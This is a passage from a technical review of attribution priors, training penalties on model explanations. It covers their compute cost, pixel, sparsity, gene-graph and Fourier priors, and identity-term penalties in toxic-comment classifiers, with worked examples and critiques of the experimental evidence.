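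Erion and colleagues blamed the difference on errors in how Rieger and colleagues had re-implemented expected gradients, and on unequal conditions. In the original skin experiment, Rieger and colleagues had frozen all but the last, fully connected layers and had computed the image features and the decomposition up to those layers once, in advance. Erion and colleagues also suspected that the re-implementation used too many draws per example. On Decoy MNIST, expected gradients took 17.8 seconds per epoch and input gradients took 11.2, which is consistent with that suspicion because the two should take about the same time with a single draw.

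For training a whole network, the evidence favours Erion and colleagues. Even in the measurements by Rieger and colleagues, contextual decomposition was only slightly faster than expected gradients (17.1 seconds per epoch against 17.8) and used about 50% more memory. But contextual decomposition has an advantage when layers are frozen, because it can reuse their stored results, while a penalty on pixel gradients still requires a backward pass through every layer at each step. Erion and colleagues accept that contextual decomposition will probably be faster when it supports the architecture, only part of the network needs training, and the penalty concerns a few groups of features. If the penalty needs a separate score for every pixel, contextual decomposition needs a forward pass for each one, or 784 passes for an MNIST digit.

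### Cheaper routes

Liu and Avci saved time by treating the points between baseline and input as constants. This stopped the penalty's gradient before it reached the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside the network, so the penalty updated only the later layers. The embeddings still adapted to the changes in those layers through the ordinary loss. Liu and Avci argue that second derivatives for the embedding table are slow to compute, and that differentiating through these points would break the axioms of integrated gradients. The second argument is less convincing, because the axioms concern the value of the attribution, not which parameters training updates. Their 30-minute figure already includes this saving.

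Fel and colleagues describe a less compute-intensive way to calculate penalties on a single direction inside a network. Such a penalty needs only one number per example, the slope of the output along that direction. A modified forward pass can compute the slope by carrying the direction through the layers alongside the activations, so the method needs only one backward pass. This suits a concept that one direction encodes better than it suits pixels, since penalizing the 16 pixels of a decoy swatch separately would take 16 directions.

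Another option is to choose a network for which integrated gradients are cheap. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, remove the bias from every layer of a ReLU network. Doubling the input then doubles the output, and in general

f(αx) = αf(x) for every α ≥ 0.

Differentiating both sides with respect to x shows that the gradient is the same at αx as at x. It is therefore constant along the line from a zero baseline to the input, and the integral reduces to a single gradient:

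IGᵢ(x, 0) = xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ.

Removing the biases reduced accuracy only slightly on ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. The share of images whose correct category was among the network's top five guesses fell from 92.6 to 91.1 percent for ResNet-50, and from 90.4 to 90.3 percent for VGG-16. Hesse and colleagues also repeated an experiment by Erion and colleagues on predicting survival from medical records, with 100 training patients at a time. Expected gradients needed about 32 draws to match the method of Hesse and colleagues, and did slightly better with more. Training ResNet-50 with 32 draws took about 130 times as long as training it with their method.

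The method replaces the integral but still needs double backpropagation. The baseline also has to be zero, so the penalty can't detect a shortcut made of black pixels.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, try to do without the extra loss term. They use the tendency of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, to keep the curvature of the loss low. They find that this makes gradient-based attributions more stable under small changes to the input, in both convolutional networks and vision transformers, without additional computation. But stable attributions can still point to the wrong feature, and the method does not use a mask to specify which features to ignore. It can therefore replace a general smoothness penalty, but not a penalty for relying on a hospital tag. Other methods mask parts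 of the input and compare the outputs, which also avoids second derivatives.

### Transformers

The running times above all come from convolutional networks and don't carry over directly to transformers, the architecture of current language models. Etmann's count assumes that each activation function acts on one number at a time, but the softmax in an attention layer combines many. The softmax also rules out the bias-free method of Hesse and colleagues, because doubling the softmax's inputs doesn't double its outputs. Contextual decomposition needs separate rules for each type of layer, and Erion and colleagues warn that it may be difficult or impossible to use with attention. Gradient penalties only require software that can differentiate the network twice.

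Attribution penalties do work on large models. Fel and colleagues penalized gradient times activation while training language models of 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. The penalty targeted a direction associated with sycophancy, the tendency to give up a correct answer when a user objects. It kept sycophancy near its level before this training and preserved most of the gains on other benchmarks. The best penalty strengths λ were of the same order of magnitude at all three sizes, so finding one took only a small search between 0.1 and 1. A small search saves compute because each value tried requires another training run.

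## Image noise and hospital records: priors on expected gradients

The penalty on Decoy MNIST works because the experimenters know where the swatch is. Erion and colleagues wanted penalties for cases where nobody can mark individual features. A doctor may believe that a few measurements are enough to predict survival without knowing which ones, and nobody can say how much the 412th pixel of a photograph should matter. Erion and colleagues therefore constrained how the attributions of different features relate to each other, instead of setting a target for each feature. They designed three pattern priors, for images, gene data and health records, and applied them to expected gradients because input gradients miss saturated features and exact integrated gradients would have been too slow.

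### One random draw per example

Expected gradients average over two random quantities, the baseline and the position on the line from the baseline to the input. During training, Erion and colleagues estimate this average from very few draws. With a single draw, the procedure for an example x is as follows:

1. Take another example x′ from the same batch as the baseline. The software shifts the batch by one place, so it doesn't have to load any extra data.
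2. Draw α uniformly between 0 and 1 and form the blend x̃ = x′ + α(x − x′).
3. Compute the gradient of the output at x̃.
4. Multiply each entry by the difference between input and baseline:

φ̂ᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x̃)/∂xᵢ.

The average of φ̂ over all possible draws is exactly the expected gradient, but a single draw is a poor explanation. Hesse and colleagues point out that it loses completeness and most of the other properties that justify the method. They also tested how well different attributions rank the pixels of ImageNet photographs. They blurred the pixels in order, starting with those ranked as contributing least to the correct class, and measured how well the network maintained its output for that class. Expected gradients with one draw scored 4.92, about a third of the way from a random ranking (3.68) to integrated gradients with 128 points (7.57).

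Training can tolerate this noise because the weights change only a little at each step, so the errors of successive draws partly cancel. Erion and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with two correlated features, where the penalty had to remove the model's dependence on one of them. Expected gradients with one draw had the shortest convergence time, 0.150, compared with 0.250 for input gradients and 0.989 for integrated gradients. More draws increased the total number of gradient computations needed. But this argument depends on thousands of updates, and the experiment on patient records had far fewer.

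### The pixel prior

For images, the penalty is the total variation of the attributions, which adds up the differences between vertical and horizontal neighbours:

Ω_pixel = Σₗ Σᵢⱼ ( |φˡᵢ₊₁,ⱼ − φˡᵢ,ⱼ| + |φˡᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ − φˡᵢ,ⱼ| ).

Here φˡᵢ,ⱼ is the attribution of the pixel in row i and column j of image l. The formula follows from assuming that the differences d between neighbouring attributions are independent and follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and the density (λ/2) · e^(−λ|d|). The negative logarithm of this density is λ|d| plus a constant. Summing over all pairs of neighbours gives λΩ_pixel plus a constant, so adding the penalty to the task loss amounts to searching for the most probable model under this assumption.

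Absolute differences allow sharp edges, such as the border of a digit. If the attributions along a row rise from 0 to 1, the penalty is 1 whether they rise in one jump or in four equal steps. With squared differences, the penalty would be 1 for the jump and 0.25 for the gradual rise, which would favour blurred edges.

Erion and colleagues divide each attribution map by its standard deviation before computing the total variation penalty. Otherwise, a network could reduce the penalty by shrinking all its attributions, without changing any predictions.

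Single draws raise this penalty above its exact value, as with a squared penalty. In the toy X-ray with two baselines, lung and tag have equal expected gradients, so the exact difference is 0. The absolute difference in a single draw averages 1.5 before dividing by the standard deviation.

### Accuracy on noisy images

Erion and colleagues applied the pixel prior to MNIST and to CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 small colour photographs in ten categories. They trained a small convolutional network on the digits and a VGG-16 on the photographs, both from scratch and with one draw per example. For comparison, they trained networks without a prior and networks with a penalty on the total variation of input gradients. They ran each method from five random initializations.

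They chose the λ that gave the smoothest attributions while keeping accuracy on clean test images within 1 percent of the unpenalized network's for MNIST and within 10 percent for CIFAR-10. They then added Gaussian noise to the test images. None of the networks had seen noisy images in training.

On both datasets, the networks with the pixel prior were the most accurate under noise. At high noise levels on CIFAR-10, they were more than twice as accurate as the unpenalized networks. *Learning Explainable Models Using Attribution Priors* (2019), the first version of the paper, tested a different kind of noise, in which a random 10 percent of the pixels in each MNIST image were turned black or white. The unpenalized network's accuracy fell below 50 percent, while the penalized network's stayed above 90 percent.

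Accuracy on clean images fell slightly on MNIST, from 99.3 percent for the unpenalized networks to between 98.4 and 98.9 percent for the penalized ones. On CIFAR-10, it fell from 93 to 85 percent, which more than doubled the number of errors. Erion and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to a known trade-off, in which networks trained only for accuracy use fine patterns that predict the label but that noise easily destroys.

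They also repeated the CIFAR-10 test with the stricter 1 percent limit. Clean accuracy was 92.5 percent, compared with 93.0 without a prior, and the gain in robustness was modest but still significant. Penalizing input gradients helped about as much. Expected gradients therefore have a large advantage on CIFAR-10 only when the user accepts a large loss of clean accuracy.

### Is it just general smoothing?

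Measuring accuracy on noisy images doesn't require an attribution method, so the experiment shows a real change in behaviour, but not that the change came from making *neighbouring* pixels matter equally, which was the idea behind the prior.

A linear model shows why the two are hard to separate. Suppose it uses four pixels in a row, each with brightness 1, and its attributions against a black baseline must add up to 4. If one pixel has weight 4 and the others 0, independent noise with standard deviation σ in each pixel changes the output by a standard deviation of 4σ. If each pixel has weight 1, this falls to 2σ because the errors partly cancel. Spreading the attribution over more pixels makes the model more robust, and the pixel prior encourages spreading. But the positions of the pixels don't affect robustness. The weights (2, 2, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 2, 0) both give about 2.8σ, although the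 total variation is 2 for the first and 6 for the second.

A suitable control would apply the same penalty to randomly chosen pairs of pixels instead of neighbours. If networks trained this way were just as robust, the neighbourhood structure would be irrelevant. It would also help to compare the prior with simpler ways of smoothing a network, such as training on noisy images or Drucker and Le Cun's gradient penalty, with each method tuned to the same clean accuracy. Erion and colleagues ran a similar control for their gene prior by replacing the gene network with a random one, but they ran neither comparison for the pixel prior. Their penalty on the total variation of input gradients changes the attribution method but still penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels, so it tests the choice of attribution method instead.

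The pixel prior gave more robustness with expected gradients than with integrated gradients. Most of the difference came from choosing random points on the line between the baseline and the image instead of fixed ones. With random points, using a single fixed baseline was about as robust as using many. This fits the explanation that the penalty smooths the network in general, since random points spread the penalty over many blends between images, but it would also fit a real benefit from the neighbourhood structure.

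The attribution maps are weaker evidence. Erion and colleagues fine-tuned a VGG-16 on ImageNet with the pixel prior and found smoother maps with expected gradients, and also with integrated gradients, raw gradients, and gradients multiplied by the input. They concluded that the network does treat pixels more smoothly. However, all four methods are built from the same gradients, and they compared the maps by eye. Accuracy fell from 70.9 to 69.9 percent after one epoch, and to 67.4 percent after another quarter of an epoch with twice the penalty, although they had not searched for the best settings.

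### The sparsity prior

For patient records, the aim is a model that relies on few measurements. The prior starts from the average size of each feature's attribution over all n patients:

φ̄ᵢ = (1/n) Σₗ |φˡᵢ|.

It then rewards a high Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. For p features,

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ| / (2p · Σᵢ φ̄ᵢ),  Ω_sparse = −2G.

(The paper prints n where the standard definition has p, but the difference would only rescale λ.) The coefficient is 0 when all features have the same attribution and 1 − 1/p when one feature has all the attribution.

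If four features have average attributions of 2, 1, 1 and 0, the six pairwise differences are 1, 1, 2, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 6. The double sum counts each pair twice, giving 12, and the denominator is 2 × 4 × 4 = 32, so G = 0.375. Moving all the attribution to one feature, (4, 0, 0, 0), raises G to 0.75.

The usual way to make a model sparse is an L1 penalty, which adds up absolute values. Erion and colleagues object that L1 can favour the less sparse of two models. The penalty is 4 for attributions of (4, 0, 0, 0) but only 2 for (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which uses every feature. The Gini coefficient is 0.75 for the first and 0 for the second, and it doesn't change when all attributions are multiplied by the same positive number.

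*Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) had already used the coefficient to measure attributions when comparing L1 penalties with adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes. The hypothesis was that adversarial training would give much sparser attributions than L1 at a similar accuracy. If so, training can produce sparse attributions without a penalty on attributions.

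### Predicting survival from 100 patients

The records in the main experiment come from NHANES I, an American health survey from the early 1970s, rather than from a hospital. They cover about 13,000 people and contain 35 variables, including age, vital signs and laboratory results. The variables become 118 features once each category has its own column. The task is to predict whether a person was still alive ten years later.

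Erion and colleagues randomly drew 100 people for training and 100 for validation, tested on everyone else, and repeated this 200 times. Each network had three hidden layers of 512, 128 and 32 units. For nearly every penalty, they tried 121 strengths between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁵ and kept the one that did best on the validation data.

The sparsity prior gave the highest average AUC and the sparsest models of the methods in the main comparison. The paper shows the averages only as bars in a chart, but it reports paired t-statistics. Dividing these by the square root of 200 gives the average advantage of the sparsity prior, in standard deviations of the difference from one sample to the next:

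| Sparsity prior compared with | Advantage in AUC | Advantage in sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| L1 on all weights | 0.31 | 1.13 |
| Sparse group lasso on all weights | 0.39 | 1.04 |
| L1 on expected gradients | 0.81 | 2.40 |
| Gini on input gradients | 1.07 | 0.89 |
| L1 on input gradients | 1.29 | 2.83 |
| No penalty | 1.57 | 3.24 |

(The sparse group lasso is an L1 penalty that also shrinks all the weights attached to one unit together, so that whole features can drop out.)

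If the differences roughly follow a bell curve, an advantage of 1.57 means the sparsity prior beat the unpenalized network on about 94 percent of the samples. By the same estimate, it beat the network with an L1 penalty on the weights on about 62 percent. The prior is a clear improvement over no penalty but a small one over L1, a standard method that needs no attributions.

Both parts of the prior contributed. Predictions got worse when L1 replaced the Gini coefficient, and also when input gradients replaced expected gradients. These comparisons are better evidence for the design than the image experiments because they change one part at a time.

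The gain in accuracy may be limited to small samples. In the 2019 version, Erion and colleagues also trained on 7,500 people, and all the penalties they compared could reach an AUC of 0.85. At that level, the sparsity prior only made the models sparser, giving much less weight than the other methods to features outside the six most important.

Sparsity here means the Gini coefficient of the model's expected gradients, which the prior directly maximizes, so unlike the AUC, it doesn't measure the model's behaviour. To show that the model relies on fewer measurements, one could replace the low-ranked ones with their averages and check that its predictions stay the same. A clinic would need that evidence before ordering fewer laboratory tests to save money, one of the uses Erion and colleagues suggest.

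The AUC gain is also little evidence that the prior steers a model away from misleading features. The test patients come from the same survey as the training patients, so any shortcut in the survey data would improve predictions for both groups. The experiment does show that the prior reduces overfitting.

### A replication that needed more draws

In their replication, Hesse and colleagues also found that the choice of attribution method affects how well the sparsity prior works. The AUC rose with more draws, so a single draw was not enough.

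This appears to contradict the synthetic test, in which one draw worked best. The number of updates may explain the difference. The 100 training patients fit into one batch and training lasts 100 epochs, so the network gets only 100 updates, and errors in the draws have little chance to cancel. Erion and colleagues used a single draw only for images, where training involves many thousands of updates. Hesse and colleagues also chose λ using one draw and kept that value when they added more draws, which should have favoured the single draw if it had any effect.

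### Masks from causal discovery

Later work on medical tables has returned to masks but tries to obtain them automatically. Bhasker, Kolbinger and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive-CaRe*, use an algorithm called Fast Causal Inference, which looks for patterns of statistical independence in the data to work out which variables could be causes of the outcome. It can allow for causes that nobody measured. They keep the variables that may cause the outcome, along with those that share a hidden cause with it, and penalize attribution to all the others:

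Ω = (1/N) Σₗ Σⱼ (1 − Aⱼ) · |xˡⱼ · ∂f(xˡ)/∂xⱼ|.

Aⱼ is 1 for the variables they keep and 0 for the rest, the reverse of the masks that Ross and colleagues used. The attribution is the gradient multiplied by the input. It takes only one gradient computation, but it can vanish through saturation. It is also zero whenever the measurement is zero, however much the model relies on that measurement.

Unlike the survival experiment, their synthetic dataset can test what happens when a shortcut stops working at test time. Two causes, X₁ and X₂, determine the probability of a positive outcome. A third variable, the proxy, is a consequence of the outcome, like a symptom. It averages 2 when the outcome is positive and −2 when it is negative, with a standard deviation of 1. The fourth variable, the shortcut, has the same distribution as the proxy in training but is pure noise, with a standard deviation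 of 3, in the test set. The fifth is noise in both sets.

Ordinary training rewards using the shortcut. A rule that adds the proxy and the shortcut and checks whether the sum is positive is right on 99.8 percent of training examples but only 74 percent of test examples. Bhasker and colleagues report that training with their penalty finds the robust predictors and keeps accuracy competitive.

However, a variable can be reliable without being a cause of the outcome. The proxy alone gives the right answer 97.7 percent of the time in both training and test, so it isn't a shortcut. But a correct causal graph would mark it as a consequence of the outcome, so the penalty would discourage the model from using it as well as the shortcut. Bhasker and colleagues recognize that excluding such informative variables can reduce accuracy, and they use λ to control the trade-off. A single λ can't distinguish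 the proxy from the shortcut, though, because both have exactly the same relationship to the outcome in the training data.

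## Gene expression and DNA sequence: biological knowledge as a prior

Biologists rarely know in advance which genes determine a patient's response to a drug, so they can't supply masks like the ones for the decoy digits. But they know which genes work together, what many genes do, and roughly how long the DNA sequences that proteins bind to are. Researchers have turned each kind of knowledge into an attribution prior.

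### A graph of related genes

Erion and colleagues designed a graph prior for predicting how acute myeloid leukemia (AML), a blood cancer, responds to drugs. Each example combines a patient's gene activity with the identity of one drug. The label is the concentration at which the drug kills half of the patient's tumour cells. The dataset has 30,816 examples from 218 patients and 145 drugs, and no patient appears in both the training and test sets.

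The graph comes from HumanBase, a database of gene interactions in different tissues. Let Wᵢⱼ be the strength of the link between genes i and j, and φ̄ᵢ the average size of gene i's attribution over all examples. Counting each pair of genes once, the penalty is

Ω_graph = Σ Wᵢⱼ (φ̄ᵢ − φ̄ⱼ)² = φ̄ᵀ L φ̄, with L = D − W.

L is the graph Laplacian, and D is a diagonal matrix holding the total strength of each gene's links. Suppose gene A has a link of strength 1 to gene B, B has a link of strength 0.5 to gene C, and A and C have no link. The rows of L are then (1, −1, 0), (−1, 1.5, −0.5) and (0, −0.5, 0.5). For attributions of (4, 0, 1), the penalty is

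1 × (4 − 0)² + 0.5 × (0 − 1)² = 16.5.

Moving half of A's attribution to B gives (2, 2, 1), which lowers the penalty to 0.5.

Sharing the attribution between genes A and B can improve predictions if both measure the same process, because their independent errors partly cancel, as with noisy pixels. But if only A affects the drug response and B just interacts with A, the penalty pushes the network to use an irrelevant gene.

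Erion and colleagues first trained a network normally, then fine-tuned it for five epochs, alternating between the task loss and the penalty. They measured performance by R², the share of variation in drug response that the predictions explain. The network with the graph prior had the highest R², but the margin was small, as all the methods fit on a plot with a scale from 0.34 to 0.40. Over ten retrainings, its advantage over the ordinary network was about 1.6 times the standard deviation between runs (t = 3.59, p = 0.002).

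The controls are stronger than those for the pixel prior:

- Five extra epochs without the penalty made no significant difference (p = 0.76).
- A random graph with the same number of links didn't help significantly either (p = 0.23).
- The same graph penalty on input gradients was not significantly better than no prior.
- A graph convolutional network, which has the gene graph built into its layers, did worse than the graph prior (p = 0.004). However, memory limits allowed it only one graph layer.

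The random graph rules out general smoothing as the main explanation, but it both breaks up the pairs of related genes and removes the hubs, the genes with unusually many links. Rewiring the graph while keeping each gene's number of links would show whether the pairs themselves matter.

Erion and colleagues also checked whether the most important genes belonged to known biological pathways. The ordinary network's top genes were significantly concentrated in 2 pathways, and the penalized network's in 155, several of them related to AML. This is weak evidence that the model improved. An ordinary network may use one gene from each pathway. The penalty spreads attribution to that gene's neighbours, so more pathways would reach significance even if the predictions stayed the same. Erion and colleagues call the result expected for this reason. In the published version they added a count of AML-related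 genes from another database, GeneCards, and the penalized network did better on this count as well. But genes known from leukemia research are probably often linked to each other, so the same problem may affect this count.

### Learning which genes should matter

A graph prior needs someone to decide that linked genes should have similar attributions. Weinberger, Janizek and Lee (2019), in *Learning Deep Attribution Priors Based On Prior Knowledge*, let a second network learn what makes a gene important. Its input is a short list of known properties of the gene, such as whether it regulates other genes. The two networks train together:

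minimize over f and g:  (1/n) Σₓ L(f(x), y) + λ Σₓ ‖Φ(f, x) − G(M)‖₁.

Here f is the prediction network, L is its task loss, and Φ(f, x) lists its expected gradients for patient x. M is a table with a row of properties for each gene. The second network, g, predicts each gene's importance from its row, and G(M) lists these predictions for all genes. The last term sums the absolute differences between the attributions and the predicted importances. Training alternates between one step on f and one step on g.

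Suppose two genes have identical properties but attributions of 3 and 0. The second network must predict the same importance for both, and any prediction between 0 and 3 leaves a total difference of 3. The penalty can reach zero only if f gives the two genes equal attributions. The method therefore resembles the graph prior, but it relates genes by shared properties instead of links. Every patient gets the same target, which is a drawback because a gene could matter in one patient and not in another. Weinberger and colleagues acknowledge that such a target may not suit tasks like image classification.

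They tested the method on two medical datasets. The first has 1,742 gene-expression samples from studies of Alzheimer's disease, and the task is to predict levels of amyloid-β, a protein that builds up in the brain. The second covers 217 AML patients and their responses to one drug, dasatinib. The table gives the mean squared error and its standard error over five splits of the data.

| Model | Alzheimer's | AML |
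|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.78 ± 0.15 | 0.94 ± 0.11 |
| L1 penalty on the weights | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.84 ± 0.07 |
| L2 penalty on the weights | 0.75 ± 0.14 | 0.87 ± 0.08 |
| Gene properties as extra inputs | 1.06 ± 0.24 | 1.16 ± 0.12 |
| Learned prior, random numbers as properties | 0.82 ± 0.15 | 0.92 ± 0.08 |
| Learned prior, real properties | 0.67 ± 0.13 | 0.79 ± 0.07 |

The control with random numbers matters because g could predict zero for every gene, which would turn the penalty into an L1 penalty on attributions. The real properties did better than random ones on both datasets, so the gain probably isn't just from shrinking attributions. The learned prior's error on the two datasets was 14 and 16 percent lower than the ordinary network's, but only 9 and 6 percent lower than that of a network with an L1 penalty on its weights. The 9 and 6 percent differences are smaller than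 the standard errors, so the advantage over the L1 weight penalty is uncertain.

An advantage of this method is that researchers can inspect g. In the AML experiment, g's high predictions came mostly from hubness, a measure of how connected a gene is in an expression network. Weinberger and colleagues note that biologists already suspected that hubs drive events in cancer. This result also suggests that the graph prior's random control should have preserved the hubs.

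They also found that the 200 genes g ranked highest were concentrated in many known pathways, while the top genes from a version trained on random properties were concentrated in none. But this tests g, not the prediction network. Ranking genes by hubness alone might give a similar result, because highly connected genes are likely to belong to many pathways.

### Motifs and frequencies

For DNA sequences, the useful prior knowledge is the length of motifs, the short patterns that proteins called transcription factors bind to when they regulate genes. Motifs are about 6 to 20 letters long, so if a network predicts binding from a motif, its attributions should be high over several neighbouring letters and close to zero elsewhere. In practice, attributions are often scattered over isolated letters, and they change when the same network is retrained from a different random start.

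*Fourier-transform-based attribution priors improve the interpretability and stability of deep learning models* (Tseng, Shrikumar and Kundaje, 2020) penalizes this scatter. A Fourier transform rewrites the attributions along a sequence as a sum of waves, each completing a whole number of cycles over the sequence. In a sequence of 1,000 letters, a wave that repeats every 8 letters completes 125 cycles. If a block of 8 letters has equal attributions and the rest have none, about two thirds of the total wave magnitude is in waves of 125 cycles or fewer. If only one letter has a nonzero attribution, all the waves have equal magnitude, and the share is a quarter.

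The penalty first smooths the attributions slightly and divides the wave magnitudes by their sum, giving shares m̂ᵢ that add up to 1. It is then

Ω_Fourier = 1 − Σᵢ wᵢ m̂ᵢ,

where wᵢ = 1 for i ≤ T, and wᵢ = 1 / (1 + (i − T)ˢ) for i > T.

Tseng and colleagues chose T by assuming that no motif is shorter than 6 or 7 letters, which gives a T of around 150 for a 1,000-letter sequence. They set s = 0.2, so a wave 100 cycles above T has a weight of 0.28. If half the magnitude were in that wave and half below T, the penalty would be 1 − (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.28) = 0.36.

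Because the penalty uses shares, the network can't lower it by shrinking all its attributions. Moving a motif along the sequence doesn't change the wave magnitudes, so nobody has to mark where the motifs are. The smoothness prior of Erion and colleagues penalizes every rise and fall in the attributions, which discourages the network from using many motifs. When Tseng and colleagues adapted it to DNA and tuned its strength, the validation loss was 0.268, compared with 0.262 for the Fourier prior.

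### Stability, motifs and accuracy

Tseng and colleagues used four datasets. Three record where transcription factors bind (SPI1, GATA2, and the trio Nanog, Oct4 and Sox2), and the fourth records which DNA is accessible in K562, a leukemia cell line. On each dataset they trained binary models, which predict whether there is a signal, and profile models, which predict its strength at every letter. The penalty acted on input gradients, but for evaluation they used DeepSHAP, which compares each sequence with shuffled versions of itself.

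The penalty made attributions more similar across random initializations on every dataset. The similarity score rose by 21 to 63 percent for binary models and by 6 to 22 percent for profile models. For SPI1, the score between a profile model trained on 1 percent of the data and one trained on all of it rose from 78 to 233. However, the penalty favours smooth attributions, and smooth maps may agree more even when the underlying models differ just as much. Smoothing the unpenalized networks' maps after training and comparing them again would show how much of the gain comes from smoothness alone.

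For the trio of transcription factors, Tseng and colleagues ran a better test with independent binding data from ChIP-nexus, an experiment that locates bound sites to within about 10 letters. The penalty raised the share of attribution on these sites from 69 to 79 percent for profile models, but only from 81 to 83 percent for binary ones. A program that searches attributions for recurring patterns found two known Nanog motifs, ATCAA and GGAAAT, in the penalized profile model but found neither in the unpenalized one.

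The Fourier prior improved accuracy only slightly, raising the binary models' test accuracy by 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points for the best of 30 random initializations. An L2 penalty on the weights improved SPI1 predictions more, but the attributions matched measured binding regions less well than with no penalty, so better predictions don't guarantee more accurate attributions. In the paper's NeurIPS reviews (2020), one reviewer asked the researchers to state openly that models trained with the Fourier prior predict less accurately than models trained with standard regularization.

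The reviewers also pointed out a case where the prior could be wrong. If one letter in a motif doesn't match the protein's preferred pattern, it should have a negative attribution between positive ones. The prior penalizes rapid changes like this, so it discourages a correct explanation. Very short motifs, such as some RNA-binding protein motifs, could cause a similar problem.

Regulatory DNA often contains more of the letters G and C than other DNA, so a network can predict binding partly from this composition without finding the motif. To test this shortcut, Tseng and colleagues generated artificial sequences in which the background of the positive examples had up to 4 percentage points more G and C. As the difference grew, the unpenalized network gave the background letters more attribution, while the penalized network mostly did not. This is probably because G and C are scattered among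 A and T, so attributions based on composition vary sharply from letter to letter. However, this result only describes attributions. Comparing the networks' accuracy on sequences without the extra G and C would have measured reliance on the shortcut.

### Building the prior into the network

Instead of penalizing attributions, researchers can restrict the network itself. Milia, Tshimanga and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating gene regulatory priors into Transformer attention with scTransformer*, did this in a transformer that classifies brain cells into 17 subtypes from their gene activity. Attention weights set how much information each gene's representation takes from the others. Milia and colleagues compute them as

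A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d + M),

where QKᵀ/√d contains the usual attention scores. The entry of M is 0 for an allowed pair of genes and −∞ for a forbidden one, which makes the forbidden weight exactly zero. A transcription factor may take information from itself and from the genes it is known to regulate, while other genes may take it only from themselves.

The mask had little effect on accuracy. With all the training data, accuracy was 91.1 percent with the mask and 90.8 percent without it, a difference within the variation between runs. With a quarter of the data, accuracy was 87.8 percent with the mask and 86.9 percent without it. An unmasked model that could also use genes outside the regulatory network reached 91.7 percent.

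Agreement between runs changed more. Over ten random seeds, the unmasked models had similar accuracy but picked almost entirely different sets of top genes. The masked models agreed much more. Some of this agreement may come from the mask itself, because all the masked models share the same allowed connections and can build the final cell representation only from transcription factors, which leaves fewer genes to choose from.

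Unlike a penalty, a hard mask guarantees that the model can't use forbidden connections, and it needs no second derivatives. But it also prevents the model from learning a real interaction that is missing from the database, however strong the evidence in the data. Milia and colleagues suggest addressing this with a finite penalty on forbidden connections. A mask on attention also limits which genes can exchange information, but it doesn't control how much the prediction depends on any one gene, as an attribution prior does.

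Neither approach is clearly better on current evidence. Milia and colleagues compared their mask with a model that had no prior, not with a soft penalty, and they used a single dataset. The AML experiment compared the two approaches using the same gene graph. The soft penalty performed better, but the network it was compared with had only one graph layer.

### Checking the model with mutations

Biologists can measure what a DNA model relies on by changing its input. *Discovering epistatic feature interactions from neural network models of regulatory DNA sequences* defines a letter's importance under in-silico mutagenesis as the largest change in the model's output when any of the other three letters replaces it. For a sequence of 1,000 letters, this takes 3,000 altered copies. If a penalty has improved the model, mutations inside real binding sites should change its output more than before,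 and mutations in the background should change it less. Single mutations can miss a motif that occurs twice, because the second copy may be enough to keep the prediction the same. Mutating both copies together helps detect such motifs.

In *Utilizing Mutations to Evaluate Interpretability of Neural Networks on Genomic Data*, Ozbulak, Kang and colleagues (2022) used point mutations to compare seven attribution methods on models that predict where cells start building a protein. Layer-wise relevance propagation was the most faithful. Because the methods differed in faithfulness, the choice of method affects any check based on attribution maps, including the pathway counts and the overlap with binding sites.

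Planted signals allow a stricter test because the right answer is known. Tseng and colleagues inserted SPI1 motifs into artificial DNA and found that the motifs received 22 percent of the attribution without the Fourier prior and 66 percent with it. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* (Reynolds and Pan, 2025) applied the same idea to real genetic data from about 300,000 people. Reynolds and Pan added artificial variants with known effects to measure how many an attribution method finds, and variants with no effect to measure how often it flags them by mistake. Researchers could use the same design to compare a penalized model with an unpenalized one.

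Agreement between runs can be measured without knowing the correct explanation, but networks can also agree on a shortcut. In the toy colour images of Ross and colleagues, the unpenalized network learned the corner rule on every restart. Measuring agreement helps rule out explanations that depend on the random seed, and laboratory experiments can then test the ones that remain. For a DNA model, researchers can mutate the real sequence and measure whether the protein still binds. For a drug-response model, they can switch off a highly ranked gene in tumour cells and measure whether the cells' response to the drug changes as predicted.

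## Toxic comments: penalizing attributions to identity terms

Classifiers that screen online comments for abuse can learn to treat a word such as "gay" as a sign of abuse in itself. The word is then a shortcut, like the hospital tag on an X-ray, but it is easier to mask because one list of words covers the whole dataset. Unlike the tag, though, the word is sometimes part of what makes a comment abusive.

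### A skewed dataset

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced the problem to the training data. They used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters had labelled a comment toxic if it was rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave the discussion. "Gay" appeared in 3 percent of the toxic comments but in only 0.5 percent of all comments. Since just under 10 percent of comments were toxic, the share of toxic comments among those containing "gay" was about

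0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 = 58 percent.

The same calculation gives about 6 percent for "heterosexual".

Few of these comments use "gay" in a friendly way, so a network trained on them has few examples from which to learn when the word is harmless. Liu and Avci trained a convolutional network on 95,692 of the comments, and the network gave "I am gay" a 0.915 probability of being toxic, compared with 0.085 for "I am straight". Integrated gradients attributed most of the first score to the word "gay".

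### A target of zero

Each word's embedding has 128 numbers. Integrated gradients gives each of these numbers its own attribution, and Liu and Avci add them up to get the attribution of word i,

aᵢ = Σ_d IGᵢ,d,

although positive and negative entries can cancel in this sum. They then train on

cross-entropy + λ Σᵢ (aᵢ − tᵢ)².

The target tᵢ is 0 for words on a list of identity terms. For every other word, tᵢ equals aᵢ, so the difference is zero and the word is not penalized.

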